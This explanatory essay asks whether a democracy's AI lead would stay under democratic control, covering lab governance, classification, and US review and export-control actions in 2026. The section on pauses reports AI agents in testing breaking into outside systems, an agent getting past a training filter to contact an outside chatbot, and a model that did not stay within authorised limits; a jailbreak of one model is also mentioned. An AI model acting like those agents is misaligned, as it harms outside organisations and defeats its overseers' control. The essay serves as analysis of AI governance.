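# Whether a democracy's AI advantage would be under democratic control

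## What would it mean for a democracy to control its AI advantage?

Private companies, known in the field as laboratories, build nearly all frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their time. The best-known laboratories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are American, and several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as able as skilled people at nearly all mental work. Politicians often describe the effort as a race between countries. Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026) that President Donald Trump opposes slowing American development because "whoever wins AI wins".

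Particular people would hold the winning AI system, though talk of winning treats a country as one actor. They would be executives and engineers at a company, officials at an agency, or some mixture of the two. Even if the country is a democracy, its voters and legislators may not have any control over what those people do.

### The hope of a democratic lead

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about what AI could do for health, poverty and economic growth. Its pages on peace and government are the best-known expression of the hope that democracies will lead in AI. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one) on powerful AI", a phrase the physicist Max Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars*, a critique of the plan. The coalition would secure its own supply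 of chips and delay its adversaries' access to them. Its lead would give it military superiority, and it would share the benefits of the technology with countries that backed it. In time, even its opponents would do better by joining than by competing.

Amodei returned to the plan several times in 2026. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" could both defend itself against autocracies and contain them. The fullest version is in his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other against hostile AI. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. His model for these safeguards includes a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*,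 he asked companies in democratic countries to coordinate on slower development without giving up the American lead. He followed this on 30 November with principles for legislation, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes one of his reasons for not stopping altogether: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The case for the plan rests largely on what a rival might do with the same lead. Amodei expects powerful AI to let a government read its citizens' communications at scale, list those who disagree with it and police them with drones. He thinks a population without such AI of its own would find that government very difficult to overthrow. Democracies have courts, legislatures and elections to constrain leaders who might use AI this way, and the plan relies heavily on those institutions. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs,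 so citizens would have only as much control over the coalition's AI as their own country gave them.

### The objection

The objection to this hope has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A large enough lead in AI is decisive: its holder could impose its will on rivals, at home or abroad.
2. Few people hold the capability.
3. Secrecy hides what they do with it from voters and from most of the voters' representatives.
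4. So a "democratic victory" in AI may be a victory for those few people, who happen to live in a democracy.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that voters cannot control what they cannot see, which is true of only some secret decisions.

The easiest premise to support is that few people hold the capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that frontier AI is easier to regulate internationally because it depends on enormous, visible infrastructure and on chips from a concentrated supply chain, so rules can focus on the five to ten biggest companies. The same concentration makes it easy for a few people to keep the capability. According to Kumari, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has named excessive concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two main risks of AI.

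Amodei concedes much of the objection. In January he ranked the actors he feared might misuse AI to take or entrench power: the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies competitive in AI second, non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. He worries about democracies because a government that turns its forces on its own people normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom will refuse, whereas AI tools need very few operators. He added in June that AI could confer enormous power while "routing around existing mechanisms of democratic oversight", and that neither governments nor companies could safely be trusted with all of it. He still wants to arm democracies with AI, and says they should use it for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This does not settle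 who decides whether a given use has crossed the line, though Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to help oversee the most dangerous uses.

Tegmark has a different objection to the plan. He writes in *The Hopium Wars* that in a race to AGI between the United States and China, "the only winners will be machines". The objection above is about which people would control the machines, assuming that people keep control at all.

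### When a lead would be decisive

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, explains how a lead in AI could become decisive. Forethought calls the note work in progress, on a line of research it does not currently plan to pursue, so its argument is tentative. If developers know how to make an AGI behave as they intend, the first project to build one must decide whose intentions count. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would settle unclear cases and could rewrite the system's rules. The board would therefore control the AGI and any later systems the project built. If AI that improves AI then caused capability to rise very rapidly (an "intelligence explosion"), the project would soon have systems far more capable than anyone else's. Forethought suggests that the project might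 automate almost the whole economy, build up an army very rapidly or disarm other military powers without bloodshed. It admits that all this is speculative.

At that point the project would determine what happened next for everyone else. It might share its power by publishing its models or by giving political leaders the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computers run it. But the project would be free to refuse. This should trouble anyone who supports democracy, because voters do not control a power that its holders can choose to keep or give up.

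According to Forethought, the claim depends on the speed of AI progress, its scale (how long rapid progress continues, and so how capable the resulting systems are) and its concentration (how far the project can advance without relying on outsiders). Nobody knows how any of these will turn out. Forethought says only that the evidence cannot rule out progress that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

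There is some evidence of rapid progress. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, though this is a developer's account of his own industry. Concentration looks less certain. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modelled the cost of data centres in different countries and concluded that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Forethought itself notes that other countries could obtain the model weights by threatening to withhold essential parts of the chip supply.

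Others doubt that a better model would bring domination at all. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military supremacy when manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also decide what a country can do. The Vietnam War gives him some support, since the United States lost despite having far better technology than North Vietnam. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to overcome these constraints. Amodei responds to a related doubt, that nuclear weapons would deter any conqueror. He writes that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, though he allows that neither may prove feasible. He also holds that only a country with comparable AI could defend itself.

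The evidence does not settle this dispute, but democratic control could fail even if no country could dominate the world. An AI lead too small to defeat China could still be more than enough against journalists, opposition parties or protesters, who have no comparable AI. Amodei makes the related point that several powers might balance one another abroad while each repressed its own population. A decisive advantage at home therefore requires a smaller lead than one abroad, and doubts about conquest do little to change that.

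Ownership also matters. Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government to become a de facto world government, because the company's state can monitor it and, if necessary, seize it. A government project has no such overseer. Forethought still favours a government-led project, though its reasons raise other difficulties.

### Four tests of democratic control

Political scientists have mostly studied this sort of control as accountability. Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a parliament, a court or the public. The actor has to tell the forum what it has done, the forum can ask questions and debate the answers, and the actor may then face consequences. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, writing in 2005 about abuses of power in world politics, described accountability as the right of some people to hold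 others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. They pointed out that accountability in this sense works after the fact, so it prevents abuse only to the extent that people expect and fear the sanction. Other checks work beforehand, such as requiring two branches of government to agree before either can act.

Nobody may be able to undo a decision about a decisive capability, so a democracy needs both sorts of check. Democratic control here means the ability of voters and elected bodies to do four things, in time to matter:

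- know of a decision, including the reasons for it;
- authorise it, by a vote or by a law specific enough to cover it plainly;
- stop or reverse it, through a power that they could really use, such as cutting off its money;
- sanction those who made it, for example by dismissal, prosecution or defeat at an election.

An institution can partly pass these tests. Telling eight legislators about an operation is better than telling none, but worse than telling a full committee. Timing also matters, because an inquiry that reports ten years later may give citizens a full account when it is too late for them to stop the operation.

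Bovens's forum has to be someone other than the actor, so a president can be the forum for an agency, supervising it on the voters' behalf, but not for himself. Some would say that a president's order is democratic authorisation enough because Americans elect him. Election does give the order a mandate, but when the decision is his own, the forum for the tests has to be Congress and the electorate.

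### The chain of delegation

Voters do not make such decisions directly. They delegate to legislators, legislators to the executive (the president or government of the day and the agencies under its direction), the executive to a particular agency, and the agency often to a contractor. In the United States, voters also elect the president separately from the legislature, which creates a second chain of delegation to the same agency. Political scientists such as Kaare Strøm treat each link as a relation between a principal who delegates a task and an agent who carries it out. The principal may choose an agent whose aims differ from its own, or the agent may do things that the principal cannot observe.

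Voters have one or two choices at an election to express their judgment on hundreds of issues, and they cannot judge what is kept secret from them. Legislators write laws in general terms, often years before a technology exists, and the executive then decides what those laws cover. A small number of ministers and political appointees run government agencies for a few years at a time, and the permanent staff know far more than they do.

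Frontier AI puts the most strain on the link between agency and contractor. Amodei observes that AI companies know best how to use their own models, so an agency that buys a model may depend on the seller to learn what it can do. The seller has to satisfy its investors as well as the agency. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets Americans request federal agencies' records, does not apply to the company directly.

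### What classification is

Secrecy can weaken all these links at once. In national security, its legal form is classification, which restricts information to people who hold a security clearance and have an official need to know. In the United States the main rules come from presidential orders, though a separate statute covers nuclear secrets. Under the order President Barack Obama signed in 2009, information is Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Officials with delegated authority make that judgement. The order forbids them to classify anything to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and it requires eventual declassification, with exceptions that can last for decades. Agencies also put some programmes in compartments closed to most people with a Top Secret clearance.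 Members of Congress need no clearance, but only some are told about the most sensitive matters, and they often cannot tell colleagues or voters. Commercial secrecy is separate, and a laboratory can keep a new model to itself without the government classifying it.

### A free country that fails every test

Suppose a laboratory in a democracy builds an AI model that finds unknown software flaws far faster than any earlier model. The company tells only a government agency with which it has a classified contract. Officials there want to use the model to disable the control systems of a rival country's ports. Their lawyers decide that a ten-year-old law on the defence of computer networks permits this, and they classify the opinion. A small committee of senior officials approves the operation, and two dozen people, half of them the company's engineers, carry it out over a weekend. The rival guesses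 who did it and attacks hospital networks in return. Patients suffer, but the public never learns why the networks failed. The next year's election is free and honest, but voters can't judge the operation because they don't know about it.

Neither voters nor legislators knew of the decision. The legislature had passed a law, but its members did not have an operation like this in mind when they voted, so the authorisation really came from the lawyers. No outsider could have stopped the operation in a weekend, and a later vote could not undo the retaliation. Since the public does not know that anyone made a decision, it cannot punish those who did. The officials may have chosen wisely, but the tests measure only whether the public had any say.

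American law is stricter than this. Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. For a covert action, the president must sign a written finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees, normally before the action begins. Under the 48-hour rule, some members of Congress would learn of the attack on the ports too late to refuse it, but they could question the officials in closed session and press their colleagues to deny funding for the next one.

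Delegation is compatible with democratic control if voters can take back the power they delegated. Central bankers set interest rates without a public vote, but under a public mandate that the legislature can change. Some secrecy is also compatible with democratic control. Few citizens want newspapers to publish the route of a troop convoy, and a legislature can openly permit a kind of operation and set its limits while letting the details stay secret. Some theorists hold that secrecy is legitimate where citizens have openly approved the rules for keeping it.

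The two are harder to manage together. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained in 1984 that legislators can oversee agencies without watching them all the time by relying on "fire alarms", their term for complaints from citizens, firms and interest groups that an agency has harmed. Classification prevents most of these complaints, because the people harmed do not know who harmed them, or even that anyone did. In the invented case, the hospitals' patients had good reason to complain but did not know that their own government's decision had come first. A legislature that wants to control power of this kind needs its own overseers with access to the classified work, enough technical knowledge to understand it, and the authority to refuse.

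## Who decides inside the companies that build frontier AI?

In an ordinary company each share carries one vote, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. But at each of the five American companies best known for frontier models, a founder, a group of founders or a body with a public mission has more say than its financial stake would normally give it.

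OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose named in the charter and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for neglecting that balance. Google, Meta and SpaceX are conventional companies. SpaceX now owns xAI, which was a Nevada benefit corporation until it gave up that status in 2024.

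The table shows who had power over each chief executive in late 2026.

| Company | Legal form | Controlling votes | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Body with a public mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | The foundation appoints the company's directors | The company's board, whose members the foundation can replace | OpenAI Foundation |
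| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 | Seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects four of seven directors | The board | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace | None |
| Meta | Listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | None |
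| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | Elon Musk | SpaceX's board, subject to Musk's votes | None |

### Control through founders' shares

Founders usually keep control by issuing two classes of shares. Suppose a founder holds 13 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and outside investors hold the other 87, with one vote each. The founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60 per cent, and wins any vote decided by a simple majority. Zuckerberg's position at Meta is close to this. He is also the chief executive and chairman, and the directors who could dismiss him need his votes to keep their seats.

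Page and Brin hold similar ten-vote shares in Alphabet, though neither is its chief executive. Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Musk is both the chief executive and the dominant shareholder of SpaceX. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* says that SpaceX's recent share offering concentrated power with him.

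Founders defend these shares as protection from investors who want quick profits. A founder who cares about safety could use them to accept a loss, but they protect a careless founder just as well. The same Straits Times article recalls that Meta pushed back for years against shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. Those shareholders could not make Zuckerberg act on the problem, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve legal claims over it.

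### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI tried to avoid this kind of personal control. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with the non-profit's board in charge of both. The directors' duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Investors had no vote on who the directors were, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, did not have a seat on the board.

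On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave almost no details. On Monday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed the letter. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

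A law firm's review, finished in March 2024, concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman's supporters can fairly say that a board owes its staff a better explanation before it dismisses a successful chief executive, and the directors might have held out longer if they had given one. But the episode shows that a legal power has little force when the people and the money can go elsewhere. The board had an undisputed right to dismiss Altman, yet employees and a large investor overruled it in less than a week.

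### The price of OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Attorney General (2025), whose office reviewed the plan for over a year. State attorneys general had a say because OpenAI was a charity, and they enforce the law that requires charitable assets to be used for their stated purpose. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so both states were involved.

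In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to step in. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and said it remained committed to its founding principles. By then, pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware had led OpenAI to change its plan and announce that the non-profit would stay in control of a new public benefit corporation. The two states let the deal go ahead in October. It left the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft with about 27 per cent.

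OpenAI accepted a list of conditions in return. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had opposed the change, counts 20 concessions. The most important ones work as follows:

- When they decide on safety and security, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests.
- The foundation has approval rights over those decisions, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model.
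- The foundation has a right of access to the company's models, staff and advanced research.
- Senior company officials report to the attorneys general every quarter, and members of the foundation's board do so twice a year.
- The attorneys general get 21 days' notice before any change that would restrict the foundation's powers, and they can go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms.

OpenAI also agreed to keep both headquarters in California, in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) published. Not For Private Gain still considers the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but calls it a substantial improvement on the first plan.

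Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board did try to assert itself in November 2023, but the attempt failed so quickly that it supports his argument. Under the new arrangement, the foundation and the company began with almost the same people on their boards, so it is hard to imagine the foundation overruling the company. The conditions might not last, either. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement to make a share offering easier.

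The restructuring is nevertheless the clearest case of elected officials changing who controls a frontier laboratory. The two attorneys general, both elected, told OpenAI that its first plan was unacceptable, and the company changed it. They had this power because OpenAI had started as a charity. No other large laboratory had, so the same officials have no comparable power over Google, Meta, Anthropic or xAI.

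### Anthropic's trust

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation and later added an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of share that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number it can elect grew in stages (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic describes the trust as five people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and the trust is set up to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the public vote on who they are.

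By late 2026 the trust could fill four of the seven seats on the board. In principle, it could remove Dario Amodei by asking its four directors to vote for his dismissal and, if they refused, replacing them with others who agreed. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss him. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they do not decide what a model may do or who may buy it. The Swiss magazine Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, though this power seems to be mainly indirect. The company must warn the trust before certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and the trust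 can then act through its directors.

The trust had not fully used even its power to appoint directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), the trust had the right to fill four board seats, a majority, but one had been empty since May. As of early October, it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. The agreement that governs the trust was not public at that point either, so outsiders could not easily judge how independent the trustees were.

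Investors could also override the trust, because its designers let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The designers described this as a failsafe, and Fortune reports that such a majority could end the trust altogether. The failsafe makes sense for investors who worry about five unaccountable trustees, but it also means that the people the trust should restrain could abolish it if they had enough votes.

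Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, in the largest offering on record. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust kept its four board seats, and the listing gave the founders more control. A company that the seven co-founders own together holds a single new share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces this design partly to Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies.

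According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast the founders' 50.1 per cent of the company's votes. If no majority of founders agrees, those votes generally follow the ordinary shareholders'. Dario Amodei therefore needs at least three of his co-founders to win a founders' vote, whereas Zuckerberg needs no one else's support. The founders' control still far exceeds their stake. Their holdings in the prospectus total about 1.7 billion shares, roughly an eighth of the company at the offering price. Selling more ordinary shares will not dilute their 50.1 per cent of the votes.

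These changes protect Anthropic from a takeover by investors who care only about profit. They may also make the trust safer, because if the investors' failsafe still exists and counts the founders' share, no large majority could form without the founders. But every director now owes their seat to either five trustees or seven founders. The trust also has the weakness that defeated OpenAI's board, since trustees who forced Amodei out would have to persuade thousands of employees to stay.

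### What outsiders don't know a company has

All these boards and trusts depend on information from management. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, can begin long before the public knows the model exists. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For about seven months, its staff and a few partners had a model far better than anything legislators or rival companies could try.

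Delaying a model's release is often sensible, since the company needs time to test it. Its executives may also have reasons to wait that the public would not share. A model that speeds up AI research is most valuable to its developer while competitors lack it, and a model that finds software flaws is dangerous to sell. The better a model is at either task, the stronger the case for not releasing it. So outsiders are likely to know least about the models that come closest to providing a decisive advantage.

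Directors may also know little about what their company is doing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned of the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. ChatGPT was not a powerful secret system, since it used a model that the company was already selling in another form, but the episode shows how late a board with formal control could learn of the company's actions.

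A stock-market listing makes some facts public. Anthropic's amended prospectus disclosed how many shares each founder held and about $895 billion in commitments to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. But securities law serves investors, and a company can warn them of its losses, debts and general risks without describing what an unreleased model can do. California now requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the developers make those assessments themselves.

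### Promises and pauses

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. The company promised to pause if a model's abilities exceeded what those safeguards could handle. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones will continue and the pause will do little for safety.

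The argument may well be right, and Anthropic made the change publicly. But only the people who had made the original promise could hold the company to it. The policy allowed the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, without the consent of anyone outside the company. Anthropic made the change because of competition, which was the pressure the pledge was meant to withstand.

At the listing nine months later, Amodei made a new promise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that neither business nor political pressure would sway the company. The promise is as voluntary as the pledge Anthropic withdrew in February, and its terms are vaguer.

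Both companies slowed down in the summer of 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On 7 August, OpenAI said that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest on its own scale. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, it announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

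Anthropic had similar problems that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent got past a filter during training on the 20th and contacted an outside chatbot. By 25 September the company had paused other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models, and it said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the next version of Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

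The companies deserve credit for the pauses, which delayed valuable products and which no law required. But in each case management decided when to stop, how much to stop and what would count as safe enough to start again. Outsiders learned of several pauses only after they had begun, and of some only after they had ended. In July, even OpenAI's own executives did not know for several days what their system had done.

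### Applying the four tests

Voters can now find out a good deal about who owns these companies, but much less about what the companies have built. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have better access to OpenAI through regular meetings with its officials, but they cannot publish everything they hear.

No elected body authorised any of these companies to train a particular frontier model. A free country does not require firms to get legislative approval for most products, but a decisive AI advantage is different because its owner could impose it on people who never chose to buy it. The closest thing to authorisation so far is the two states' decision not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, which settled who would control the company but not what it might do with its models.

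The power to stop a company is also patchy. The two attorneys general can take OpenAI to court, but they answer to voters in only two states. An opinion article in Common Dreams points out that the federal Securities and Exchange Commission can delay a share offering but cannot block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous. Congress could outlaw almost any of this, but not in the two weeks that a pause lasts.

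Sanctions are mainly financial. People who can prove that a company harmed them can sue it, and Meta's settlement shows that the sums can be large but can take many years to win. Voters cannot dismiss a chief executive, and neither can ordinary shareholders at Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic.

### The constraints the companies point to

The companies can reasonably answer that many people besides voters constrain them. Customers can leave, and Anthropic's five largest account for about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Rivals sell similar models and would gain from any scandal. Investors also have leverage. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Employees showed their power at OpenAI in 2023, courts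 can award damages, and regulators can investigate. Most importantly, no AI company has an army or a police force, and each has its offices and data centres in the territory of a state that has both.

These constraints make it unlikely that a laboratory could openly defy the American government today, but each serves the interests of whoever applies it. Google's revenue targets reward growth. The staff who revolted in 2023 wanted their chief executive back, and competition helped to end Anthropic's pledge. The Common Dreams article argues that a public listing will make this worse, because once pension funds hold the shares, many investors will have a reason to fight any slowdown. Anthropic's market value rose to about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so a long pause would cost those investors a lot of money.

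Several of these constraints would also weaken as a company's lead grew. A company far ahead of its rivals would face little pressure from them, and its customers would have no better alternative. If AI did most of its research, a threat by staff to quit would matter less than it did in 2023. The state's physical power would remain a constraint the longest, provided officials knew what the company had and were willing to act against it.

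None of these groups answers to voters for how a company uses a decisive capability. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a study of essays by Altman and Amodei, Barkett (2026) argues that the laboratories' authority over the future of AI comes from "technical capacity and capital rather than from democratic mandate". Customers, investors and staff can change a company's behaviour because they can withdraw their money or work. A citizen who can withdraw neither has to rely on the government, including agencies that deal with the laboratories in secret.

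## What does the US government now decide in secret about frontier models?

The federal government reviews some frontier models before their release under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, issued without a vote in Congress. This one is public in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But Trump left officials to work out the tests, the threshold for review and the terms for companies, and by early November they had published none of these.

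### What the order set up

The order Trump signed in June is mainly about cyber security and asks companies to cooperate voluntarily. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Section 3 of the order gave a group of agencies 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework. The benchmark is a classified set of tests of a model's advanced cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A model that reaches a threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has the final say. On a narrow reading, the director sets only the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps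 in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, thinks the director also decides whether each model is covered.

The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered, give officials access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" for early access. These partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers have anything as good.

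The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a company could ignore the framework without breaking any rule in the order.

### One model's path to release

Suppose a laboratory has nearly finished a new model and decides to take part. The table follows the model from the first enquiry to general release.

| Step | Who decides | What the public can see |
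|---|---|---|
| The laboratory asks whether its model is covered | The laboratory | Nothing, unless the laboratory announces it |
| Officials test the model's cyber abilities | The agencies that run the benchmark | Nothing, because the benchmarking is classified |
| The government designates the model as covered | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | Nothing, because the threshold is classified and nobody has to announce the result |
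| Officials examine the model | The laboratory and the government, under the framework | The 30-day limit, but not the terms of access |
| Trusted partners get the model | The laboratory and the government together | Neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them |
| Everyone else gets the model | The laboratory | The release, but not the findings of the review |

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with the partners alone.

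Trump also left the rules on what officials may do with a model while they have it to the framework. This matters because the NSA may be a keen user of the models it reviews. It breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a model that finds software flaws is useful for both jobs. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In late August a senior NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026), but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

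OpenAI's Astra is one model that went through the process. The public knows this because Sam Altman said so in September and called the review "productive". CBS News points out that neither the administration nor a company has to publish a review's results or even confirm that it took place.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump disclaimed any mandatory licence, the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

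Tech Policy Press reported that the Commerce Department relaxed the controls in late June for a list of named organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19. Both dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and explain why accounts of the shutdown's length differ by a day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds it down to two weeks.

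The letter gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a particular person that specific exports need a licence. Just Security explains that officials have often used such private letters to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Applying them to the use of a model was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). An exported chip physically leaves the country, but a customer abroad who types a question to Fable 5 receives only an answer. An essay in the Harvard Law Review raises the question of whether the company has then exported anything.

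The government cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. According to reports cited by InfoQ (2026), Amazon's security team had told the White House about the jailbreak. Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any trick.

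Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the danger down. But the government gave the company only verbal evidence at first and did not publish the order, so outsiders could not check either side's account. They could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

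The order of 2 June did not prevent any of this. Its disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have. Companies can therefore decline a review without breaking the order, but they know that the Commerce Department can withdraw a model by letter.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved organisations

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages that summer. For two weeks only approved organisations could use it, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). She found no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the companies' probable judgment that resisting would be worse for them than complying. That judgment is her inference, though the Anthropic shutdown makes it plausible.

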